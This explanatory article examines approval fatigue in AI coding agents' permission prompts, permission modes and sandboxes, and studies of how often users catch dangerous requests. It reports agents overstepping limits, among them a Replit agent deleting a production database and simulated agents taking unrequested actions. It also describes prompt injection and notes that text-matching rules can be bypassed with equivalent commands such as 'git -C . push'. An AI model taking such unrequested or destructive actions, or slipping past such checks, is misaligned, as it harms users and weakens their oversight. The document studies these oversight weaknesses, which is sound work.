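# Approval fatigue and user pressure to loosen AI agent permission prompts

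## How coding agents ask for permission

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and use the network to finish a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Amazon's Kiro. Because these agents act on a real computer, most can ask the user to approve or reject an action before taking it. This request is called a permission prompt. Users approve nearly all the prompts they see, and they tend to review each one less carefully as the prompts repeat, which is known as approval fatigue. Many users switch the prompts off. Vendors now offer settings that interrupt people far less often, which raises the question of how much control users keep over their agents without the prompts.

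### Tool calls and what they can damage

Anthropic describes Claude Code as a model that reasons, a set of tools that act, and a layer of software around the two. The model can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. For example, it might call the command tool with the input `npm test` to run a JavaScript project's tests. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next call. This repeats until the task is done.

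A permission prompt appears after the agent requests a tool call and before the software runs it. The software shows the user the call and waits for a response.

Developers can read the finished code and discard it if it is bad, but they also need permission prompts because the code doesn't show which commands the agent ran along the way. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run in the same terminal. One command could send a file of passwords to an outside server, or delete a table from a live database, without affecting the project's own files, so the developer would see only a good bug fix.

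File edits are less risky than many other actions because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can go back. It has no such copy of a remote database, an outside service or a deployed website. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database, one that served real users. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the loss to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. Harm can also start with an attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the model may follow them.

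### One short session

Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic gives six steps that Claude Code might take, and Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe where Amazon's agent used to stop during the same job. Together they look like this:

1. Run the test suite to see what fails. **Prompt.**
2. Look at the error messages.
3. Find the parts of the project that the errors point to.
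4. Open them and work out what the code does.
5. Edit the files to fix the problem. **Prompt.**
6. Run the tests again. **Prompt.**

Claude Code would stop in the same places in its Manual mode, which asks before file edits and most commands. The prompt for the first step, which Anthropic reproduces, shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, no, yes with a switch to a mode that asks less, or yes with no further questions about commands that begin with `npm test`. That last answer saves an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt, so the prompt at step six never appears. The rule also applies to later sessions in the same code repository.

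The prompts at steps one and six have the same wording, but the command runs different code. `npm test` runs whatever code the project contains, and by step six the agent has rewritten some of it. A user who approves the command again, or who saved a rule allowing it after the first prompt, has approved a program that did not exist when the session began. This is usually harmless, but the prompt shows the command without the files that determine what it does.

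Three prompts are manageable, but longer tasks bring more. A reporter for Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried the default approval setting in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and had to approve actions nine times in one test session and thirteen in another. Wang and colleagues write that a single request to refactor a login module (reorganize its code without changing what it does) can set off dozens of prompts. In a sample week of interactive command-line sessions, Giri and Raina found a prompt before 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls. At that rate, a task with sixty tool calls would bring nine or ten prompts, close to the reporter's counts.

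### Rules and modes

Besides allow rules, Claude Code has ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block an action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broader deny rule. For example, if a deny rule covers every command for Amazon's cloud, an allow rule for one of those commands has no effect.

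The software enforces these rules, not the model. If a user writes "never push code without asking" in the project's instruction file, that will influence what the model attempts, but it won't stop a command from running. Because rules match the text of a command, they can miss other commands that do the same thing. For example, a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, misses the equivalent `git -C . push`.

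Few people want to write such rules one at a time, so vendors group them into permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and Cursor's *Run Modes* describe much of the same range of modes under different names.

| Mode, in general form | What runs without a prompt | Product names |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Reading files and other low-risk lookups | Manual (Claude Code, VS Code) |
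| Allow edits only | Reading, file edits and simple file commands inside the project | Accept edits (Claude Code) |
| Plan first | Reading and some exploration; edits wait until the user approves a plan | Plan (Claude Code) |
| Automated review | Whatever the saved rules or a reviewing model allow | Auto mode (Claude Code), Auto-review (Codex, Cursor), Assisted permissions (VS Code), Approve for me (Kiro) |
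| Bypass | Nearly everything | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` (Claude Code), Full Access (Codex), Run Everything (Cursor), Allow all (VS Code), `trust-all-tools` (Kiro) |

In plan mode, the user reviews a written proposal before any editing starts, rather than judging commands one by one. In Claude Code, the user then chooses whether to check each edit by hand or let the agent continue with fewer stops. With automated review, a second model makes most of the decisions instead of the user. Bypass mode removes that reviewer too, but Claude Code still obeys deny rules and, by default, prompts before a recognized attempt to delete something like the user's whole home folder. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only on an isolated machine where the agent can't damage anything valuable.

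Claude Code also has a "don't ask" mode for scripts that run unattended. It shows no prompts and refuses any action that would have needed one, unless an extension the user installed approves it. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom an agent has. This mode prompts the user as little as bypass mode does, but the agent can do much less than in Manual mode, where a person could approve the actions it refuses.

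### Asking permission and limiting reach

Coding agents can be subject to two different controls. An approval rule determines when the agent must ask for permission, while a sandbox enforces limits on what the agent's commands can reach, whatever anyone has approved in advance. OpenAI's *Sandbox* draws this distinction for Codex, where the operating system applies the limits to each command and every program it starts. By default, on a user's own machine, those programs can write only inside the project folder and temporary directories, and they have no network access.

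Under Codex's default settings, the user would see no prompts in the same failing-test session, because the test run, the edit and the rerun all stay inside the project folder. If the tests needed to download something, Codex would stop and ask for permission, since the download would cross the boundary.

By contrast, a user who approves `npm test` without a sandbox lets the test code do anything the user's own account can do. Giri and Raina acknowledge that Kiro's approvals don't limit what a command can reach once it is running. Kiro offers a separate local sandbox to limit this, but users of its editor and command-line versions have to turn it on.

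Approval and sandbox settings also vary independently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists two combinations in which Codex never prompts the user. One restricts Codex to reading files, while the other, nicknamed "yolo", has no sandbox. In VS Code, an active sandbox still restricts terminal commands after the user selects Allow all.

Prompts are still useful when an agent runs in a sandbox. Microsoft cautions that its sandbox does not cover every tool an agent can use. An agent allowed to write to the project folder can also ruin unsaved work there. And some tasks require crossing the sandbox's boundary, such as publishing a website, pushing code to colleagues, or changing a live database. Both controls are common. Of 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running and 16 let people configure the agent's scope.

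### Who controls which setting

Four parties influence how a coding agent asks for permission. The *user* gives the agent its task and answers the prompts. An *administrator* sets limits for everyone in an organization. Either can be the deployer, the person or organization that puts an agent to work and chooses its settings. The *tool vendor* makes the software around the model and decides what modes exist and which one a new session starts in. The *AI company* trains the model.

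Anthropic and OpenAI each make both coding tools and AI models. With other tools, the vendor and the model's developer can be different companies. Cursor's automated reviewer runs on a Google model, with an Anthropic model as the fallback, and Kiro's runs on an Anthropic model. VS Code can host agents from GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI in the same window. A complaint about Kiro's prompts therefore goes to Amazon, and it may not influence how Anthropic trains its models.

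Users can normally change modes at any time, with some restrictions. In Claude Code, a user can enter bypass mode only in a session that started with it enabled. Anthropic says that a project's settings file cannot start a terminal session in bypass mode. This restriction matters because people often download projects written by strangers.

Administrators can also take options away. Anthropic and OpenAI both let them forbid bypass mode, and since June 2026 they can do the same for Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they cannot. OpenAI (2026) uses such a requirement to stop its own staff from turning off Codex's sandbox.

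Codex can fetch an organization's requirements over the internet. If the fetch fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them.

None of these settings changes the model's training, which only the AI company controls. Training affects which tool calls the model writes and how often it stops to ask the user a question, such as which of two designs to use. To the user, these questions feel like the same interruption as permission prompts, which come from the software's rules rather than from the model. Software can also influence how often the model asks questions. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, removes most permission prompts and also nudges the model to keep working without asking for clarification. An agent that asks fewer questions may therefore not have been trained differently.

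### The claim in four links

Vendors themselves tell much of the story about where frequent prompts lead. Giri and Raina report that after enough of them, many Kiro users turned on `trust-all-tools`. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions developers who skip permission checks and offers automated review as a safer alternative. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, recall that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and Full Access. Carry the story one step further, into the training of models, and it becomes a claim with four links:

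1. People stop reading prompts that appear too often.
2. Users turn the prompts off.
3. Vendors respond by making wider autonomy the standard setting.
4. AI companies train their models to meet the same demand, so that the models themselves stop less often and do more without asking.

Each link can hold or fail separately. Someone might read every prompt with care and still turn them all off because waiting to answer them takes too long. A vendor might let its agent do more by default to win customers who had never complained about prompts. A model might ask fewer questions after training because it has become better at working out what people want, not because tired users pushed for it. The evidence for each link also differs. A settings file can show that a user switched the prompts off, but not whether the user had been reading them or what an AI company rewarded when it trained the model.

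## Approval fatigue and what a high approval rate shows

Approval fatigue is a decline in how closely people read permission prompts as the prompts repeat, regardless of how they answer. Someone who stops reading and approves fifty harmless commands has approval fatigue, even though all fifty approvals were right. Someone who approves every prompt but reads the fiftieth as closely as the first doesn't have it, and neither does someone who never read the prompts at all, because their attention didn't decline.

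People can be tired of permission prompts and still read them, so tiredness alone is not approval fatigue in the sense used here. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the requests they get from agents. One checked what each request was for before answering, and called this "exhausting". Another did have approval fatigue, having worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

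*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. It also cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate that attackers will wear users down on purpose.

### Vista, Android and browser warnings

Approval fatigue is older than coding agents. Microsoft shipped Windows Vista in 2007 with User Account Control. When a program tried to change the system, for example by installing software or turning off the firewall, Windows switched to a separate screen and asked the user to approve. Users complained about these prompts from the beginning, and Apple mocked the prompts in a television commercial, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008).

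In *User Account Control* (October 2008), Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi reported company data showing that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack. He worried that people were answering out of habit because there were so many prompts.

Two other findings in the post complicate that explanation. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, yet people approved a slightly larger share of the prompts they saw. If repetition alone drove the approvals, one would expect the approval rate to fall as well, although a habit could outlast the prompts that formed it. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a Vista prompt had appeared, compared with 83% when Microsoft tested new designs. A better design wouldn't have helped so much if people had simply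 stopped looking, so part of the problem was probably that the old prompts were hard to understand.

Microsoft loosened User Account Control anyway. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich explained that Windows 7 by default prompted only when software from outside Windows asked for administrator rights.

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed people a list of permissions only when they installed an app. In each group, 17% paid attention to the list, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. It's hard to call that fatigue, since many of these people had apparently never paid attention to the list.

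In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. WeLiveSecurity (2013) quotes the researchers' two explanations for the Chrome rate: people were ignoring valid warnings, or the browser was annoying them with invalid ones. A high approval rate for a coding agent could likewise mean that users are ignoring prompts that matter or that the agent is showing them unnecessary ones.

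*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that repetition itself makes people less careful. Over three weeks, people heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't make the request safer or the user less busy, so the difference is most likely due to habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. *The Fog of Warnings* adds that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, and that making the two look different reduces the effect. If the same happens with coding agents, approving dozens of routine test runs could make a user less careful about a deletion request that appears in an identical prompt.

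Vista is the closest precedent for agent prompts, but it differs in several ways. According to Russinovich, the main purpose of Vista's prompts was to let people work in less privileged accounts without constantly switching, and to push software makers to stop demanding administrator rights, rather than to provide security. That pressure seems to have worked, because the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. A coding agent writes new commands for each task, so there is no comparable list of programs to fix. Microsoft also refused to let users exempt programs of their choice, fearing that developers would then never fix them, whereas coding agents' prompts include an option to save an exemption.

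Vista often asked people to confirm something they had just started, and one user complained about being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". But with a coding agent, the user gives a goal and the model chooses the command. The user may first learn of the command from the prompt, so not reading it is riskier than it was with Vista.

### The approval rates for coding agents

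In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. In November, Giri and Raina published Amazon's figure for Kiro, which was 97.1% over one week of interactive command-line sessions.

Both companies published these numbers while promoting automated reviewers and took them as a bad sign. Anthropic wrote that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

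The rates describe only the prompts that people saw. They exclude commands covered by an allow rule and users who have switched off all prompts. The rise from 93% to 97% therefore needn't mean that Claude Code's users became more careless in five months. Anthropic's models and its users' settings were also changing, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure.

### Other reasons to approve nearly everything

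A user could approve 97 out of 100 prompts for several reasons besides fatigue, the most obvious being that the requests are fine. One Amazon employee counted 15 approval requests for basic things like `ls`, a command that lists files, and reading those requests more closely would not have changed the answers.

Users may also approve most requests because the agent has earned their trust. In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Trust is hard to tell apart from fatigue because both grow with repetition. But trust ought to fall after the agent makes a bad mistake or when the user switches to an unfamiliar agent, while a habit of clicking yes could easily continue.

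Deadlines can also make people skip reading prompts. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything. This can happen with the first prompt of the day, before any repetition, and the same person may read carefully again after delivering the work.

Finally, some prompts don't give the user enough information to decide. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing the files on people's computers, and in 31 of them such a prompt was one cause. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py`, like the `npm test` prompt, doesn't show the code that will run. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in real products are a raw command on a single line, and that these give the user less information than a preview of a file change or a written plan.

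Each of these problems would need a different remedy. Showing fewer prompts might help someone who has stopped reading them, but it wouldn't help anyone work out what `setup.py` does. Several of these reasons can also apply to the same person within a few hours. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn vendors against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Software that inferred a user's wishes from past approvals would include the careless ones.

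### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even without these complications, an approval rate reveals very little about how many dangers a user catches. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless requests that the user rejects, and *c* the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the user stops. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

The first part counts the harmless requests that the user approves, and the second counts the dangers that get through.

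Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that users reject 3% of harmless requests. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous prompts approves 96.9% of all prompts (0.999 × 0.97 + 0.001 × 0.10). A careless reviewer who catches only 13.6%, the rate that Anthropic measured among 1,053 paid testers, approves 97.0%. The careless reviewer lets through more than eight times as many dangerous prompts, but the two approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

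The gap becomes visible only when dangers are common:

| Dangerous prompts | Approval rate if the user catches 90% | Approval rate if the user catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 88.3% | 95.9% |

In the last row, where a tenth of the prompts are dangerous, a 97% approval rate would show inadequate review, because a user who rejects only 3% of all prompts can have caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

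Dangerous calls are probably much rarer than that. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of them, and Anthropic counted those blocks as mistakes. Even if every blocked call had been dangerous, and the reviewer had missed 17% of all dangerous calls, as it did in a separate test on 52 real cases, only about 0.5% of the calls would have been dangerous. The share among permission prompts could be higher, because many harmless tool calls never trigger a prompt.

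With dangers this rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people turn down harmless requests. If users rejected 7% of harmless requests instead of 3%, their approval rate would fall to 93%, but they might not catch any more dangers. Developers have many reasons to refuse a harmless request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), and only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Users often reject a request because it isn't what they wanted, so a rejection isn't much evidence that they were looking out for danger.

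After Amazon's staff began using Kiro's automated reviewer, Giri and Raina found that it approved roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The software isn't subject to fatigue, yet its approval rate was almost the same as that of Kiro's human users. The actions came from a different sample, and the software could be too lenient for other reasons. But if careful review of ordinary work also ends in approval about 97% of the time, the human approval rate is not evidence of carelessness.

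### What better evidence looks like

The simplest way to measure the catch rate is to plant bad requests, so that researchers know which ones should be caught. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or rejected each action individually let through 40.3% of the overreach.

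If those participants approved all eleven other actions, their overall approval rate was about 77%. This is lower than the 97% rate among Claude Code's users mostly because the test included so many harmful requests, so it isn't good evidence that the participants were more vigilant. Calculating separate approval rates for harmful and harmless requests avoids this confusion.

To show fatigue, a study has to find that the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate. A low catch rate alone isn't enough, because participants might have missed just as much at the start. Anthropic's paid testers did miss more of the planted dangers later in their sessions, but growing trust could also explain that. A stronger test would change only the repetition, for instance by giving some people fewer harmless prompts before the dangerous one.

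Outside experiments, researchers have to infer attention from records of what people did. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for pull requests, which are proposed code changes, submitted by agents to open-source projects. It compared the earlier and later halves of the review histories of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviewers' histories.

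Yu and colleagues ruled out some innocent explanations. The pull requests weren't getting smaller, and approvals were more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. They favor habituation over earned trust, reasoning that trusting reviewers would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly.

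That last step is doubtful. A reviewer who asks for changes usually has to explain them, so a rise in approvals would reduce comments even if attention stayed the same. People with good reason to trust an agent may also sensibly check it less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality, and if the agents' code improved, approving more of it was the right response. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, which could mean that reviewers had a growing backlog. The study shows that reviewers changed their behavior with experience, but not how much of the change was due to fatigue.

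Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners directly about their attention to permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure comes closest to the definition of approval fatigue, although people may not notice their own attention slipping, and trust could explain some of the decline.

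Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. General carelessness therefore can't fully explain these approvals. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely than others to approve several risky kinds of action unread. Wu and colleagues suggest that such changes give people something concrete to check, so the information in the prompt again seems to matter.

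### Rejected plans and approved commands

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. It takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more often.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, so a general reluctance to refuse the agent can't explain why they rejected only 3% of commands. But a rejection rate depends on how often something is wrong as well as on how often people notice. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands contained something users wanted changed, perfectly attentive users would produce Anthropic's numbers.

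Plans probably contain more faults than single commands, because a plan combines many choices about what the user meant, which approach to take and how much to change, and the user may dislike any of them. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in to correct these kinds of problems. A command such as `npm test` gives the user much less to disagree with. Once a user has approved a plan, many of the commands that follow only carry it out, so they should be easier to accept.

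Plans also tell the user more and come up less often. Either difference could lead people to read plans more closely, but only the lower frequency relates to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't give users' reasons for rejecting plans, so its figures can't separate these effects from a difference in quality. An experiment could separate them by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single command prompt for others, giving both groups the same information about it, and varying how many harmless requests they had answered beforehand. If fatigue explains the gap, people should catch the step about equally often in either form when it comes first, and miss it more often after many harmless requests.

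## How well people catch dangerous requests

Several research teams have measured how often people stop requests that should be refused. The rates range from about one in seven to three in four. Much of that variation comes from what the participants thought their job was, how often a request was bad, and how clearly the request described what would happen.

### One dangerous command per session

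For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

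Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

With this many testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The figures by session length are less certain. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the command late, or whether it chose at random when each tester would see it. If the timing wasn't random, the late group could have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, and they would have missed the command more often even if nobody's attention had declined.

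Even taken at face value, the decline during the session explains few of the misses. About five in six testers who saw the command early approved it. If all testers had caught it at the same rate as this early group, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have been reading the prompts from the start.

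A less worrying explanation is that testers could have read the command, decided that it didn't matter in a temporary environment, and approved it. Deleting everything in a home folder would be a disaster on a developer's own laptop, but it does a tester no harm in a temporary environment. The study would still have counted that approval as a miss. Asking testers afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd would have helped, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be more careful than usual. The lack of stakes probably had the larger effect, which would make 13.6% too low for developers working on their own projects, but nobody has measured by how much.

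Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study in the same post that announced automated review as the default on several plans, and a low human score strengthened the case for that change. An outside vendor recorded the answers, and a yes or no to a single prompt leaves little room for interpretation. But Anthropic decided what to test and how to present it. The post doesn't list the commands or describe the testers' experience with coding agents, so other researchers can't repeat the study from it. The software developer Simon Willison, who has warned about the security of coding agents, agreed the next day that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but he asked for more independent confirmation of the post's claims about prompt injection.

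The study is good evidence that people who are busy with something else can approve an obviously dangerous command most of the time, but much weaker evidence that developers miss 86% of the threats to their own machines.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

The people who supervised Yan's simulated day, which included seven overreach actions, did much better. Yan split the 113 participants into three groups, each with a different way of making permission decisions. The 34 who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing at random.

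Approval rates varied widely by action. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that they were traveling. Between 32% and 35% approved each of the other five actions, which included reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Without the phone call, the group's catch rate would have been about 68%.

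Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Someone who agrees to a $12 travel insurance policy may want the insurance, so some of the overreach that participants approved may reflect consent rather than inattention. Consent is a much less likely explanation when someone approves a command that destroys their files.

Another 44 people had help from a model that had reviewed each action in advance. The model let eight actions run without a prompt and sent ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreach actions, so the participant decided whether to block each one. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions.

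That result is some evidence against the idea that people miss bad requests mainly because harmless ones wear them down. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that each unnecessary request uses up attention needed for dangerous ones, so asking more often can make an agent less safe. In Yan's experiment, the model removed eight harmless prompts and none of the bad ones. Participants who saw the remaining ten knew that the agent would ask only about actions it was unsure of, yet they did no better than people who saw all 18. However, sessions averaged about eleven minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so Turan's argument could still hold for a developer who answers hundreds.

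The last 35 participants wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask, or must never act. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points).

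The rules did little to settle anything in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. The group faced 245 overreach actions in total (35 people with seven each), which ended as follows:

| What the participant's rule said | Overreach actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | All blocked automatically |
| Allow | 15 | All ran automatically |
| Ask | 199 | Participants approved 133 and rejected 66 |

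A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Participants approved 67% of the overreach actions that their rules sent back to them, while the group that judged every action approved 40%.

Yan couldn't establish what caused the gap. Selection may explain part of it, since people who strongly objected to an action could ban it and never see the prompt, leaving more willing people to answer. But selection can't explain all of it, because the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach even counting automatic blocks. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases, although the experiment didn't test this. The gap wasn't due to the extra participants Yan assigned to this group after random assignment had ended, since it was 25 points without them.

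Participants sometimes approved actions similar to ones they had said the agent should never take. Yan asked them about hypothetical versions of these actions before the task. In 56 cases, a participant said the agent should never do such a thing, chose "ask" as the rule anyway, and then received the prompt. They approved 24 of these actions. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every overreach action in that category without affecting any necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, and keeping the choice open probably seemed cautious. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, even though the groups differed in how much overreach they stopped.

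### What practitioners say they do

Surveys can't measure how often people catch dangerous requests, because nobody knows which of the requests the respondents had reviewed were dangerous. But surveys cover people working on their own projects, which neither experiment did.

Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but many take shortcuts. Respondents could pick several answers, and 33.6% said they skim requests, 31.8% check which file the request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. Most look more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) or when it is unexpected (63.6%). When an agent working in a confined environment requested permission to delete the C drive, one interviewee stopped to ask why.

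In these answers, people describe glancing at a request and reading it properly only if something looks risky. That saves a lot of time, but it works only if the danger is visible at a glance, which it isn't with `npm test`, and if the person notices it. If many of Anthropic's testers were skimming too, even a plainly dangerous command can get through.

Practitioners may also overestimate how much they understand. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. One-third of respondents admitted becoming less careful about requests, which Salerno and colleagues think is likely an underestimate. The researchers recruited partly through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

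Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. 21% said they often do so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Developers were somewhat more careful with the more obviously sensitive action, as in Salerno and colleagues' survey.

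Careful code reviewers were about as likely to do so as other developers (61% against 67%), but reviewing code is different from approving an action. A reviewer can reread a finished change and compare it with the old version, while someone answering a permission prompt has to predict what a command will do and is usually in the middle of other work.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of such problems. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven action types.

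Learning about an incident probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Some may also protect themselves by monitoring the agent's work, since 57% of all respondents said they watch its output and step in when necessary. Wu and colleagues treat unreviewed approval as a habit rather than a mistake because it can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. But only 20% of respondents keep or audit logs of what their agents do, so many of the others could struggle to find out later that they had approved something harmful.

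Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Two-thirds (66%) wanted agents to be more reliable. Smaller shares wanted to see what an agent does and why (35%), keep it within set limits (34%), or undo its mistakes (19%). At least one of these three came up in 59% of answers. When Salerno and colleagues asked what people wanted from permission systems, the most common answers were lasting records of the agent's activity (57.9%) and finer control over what it can access (56.1%). In addition, 82.2% said they would be more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment.

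Most of these safeguards would work even if the user missed a dangerous prompt. A sandbox limits the damage, a backup repairs it, and a log at least reveals it. Developers still wanted some prompts, though. Their answers about limits included approval checkpoints, and 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

### Why the catch rates differ

Three more experiments help explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%, although only one of them used approval prompts.

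In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. The participants didn't know that security was being tested, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills built a series of small features with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

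In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues showed 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Study | What participants were doing | What they had to catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Everyday and professional tasks | Deception by a compromised agent | 8.6% |
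| Anthropic | Coding tasks | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | Building features and checking the code | A hidden defect in one of three tasks | 27.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Judging requests | Six unsafe requests out of twelve | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action judged | Judging requests | Seven overreach actions out of eighteen | 59.6% |

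People caught the largest share of dangerous requests when judging the agent was their main task. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the agent acted, "like supervising a new assistant". In the two studies with the lowest catch rates, people were working on something else. Dangerous requests were also far more common in the studies with the highest catch rates, so these experiments can't show which difference mattered more. In ordinary coding, users have other work to do and dangerous requests are rare, which both suggest a catch rate closer to the lower figures. However, users' own files are at stake, which should raise the rate.

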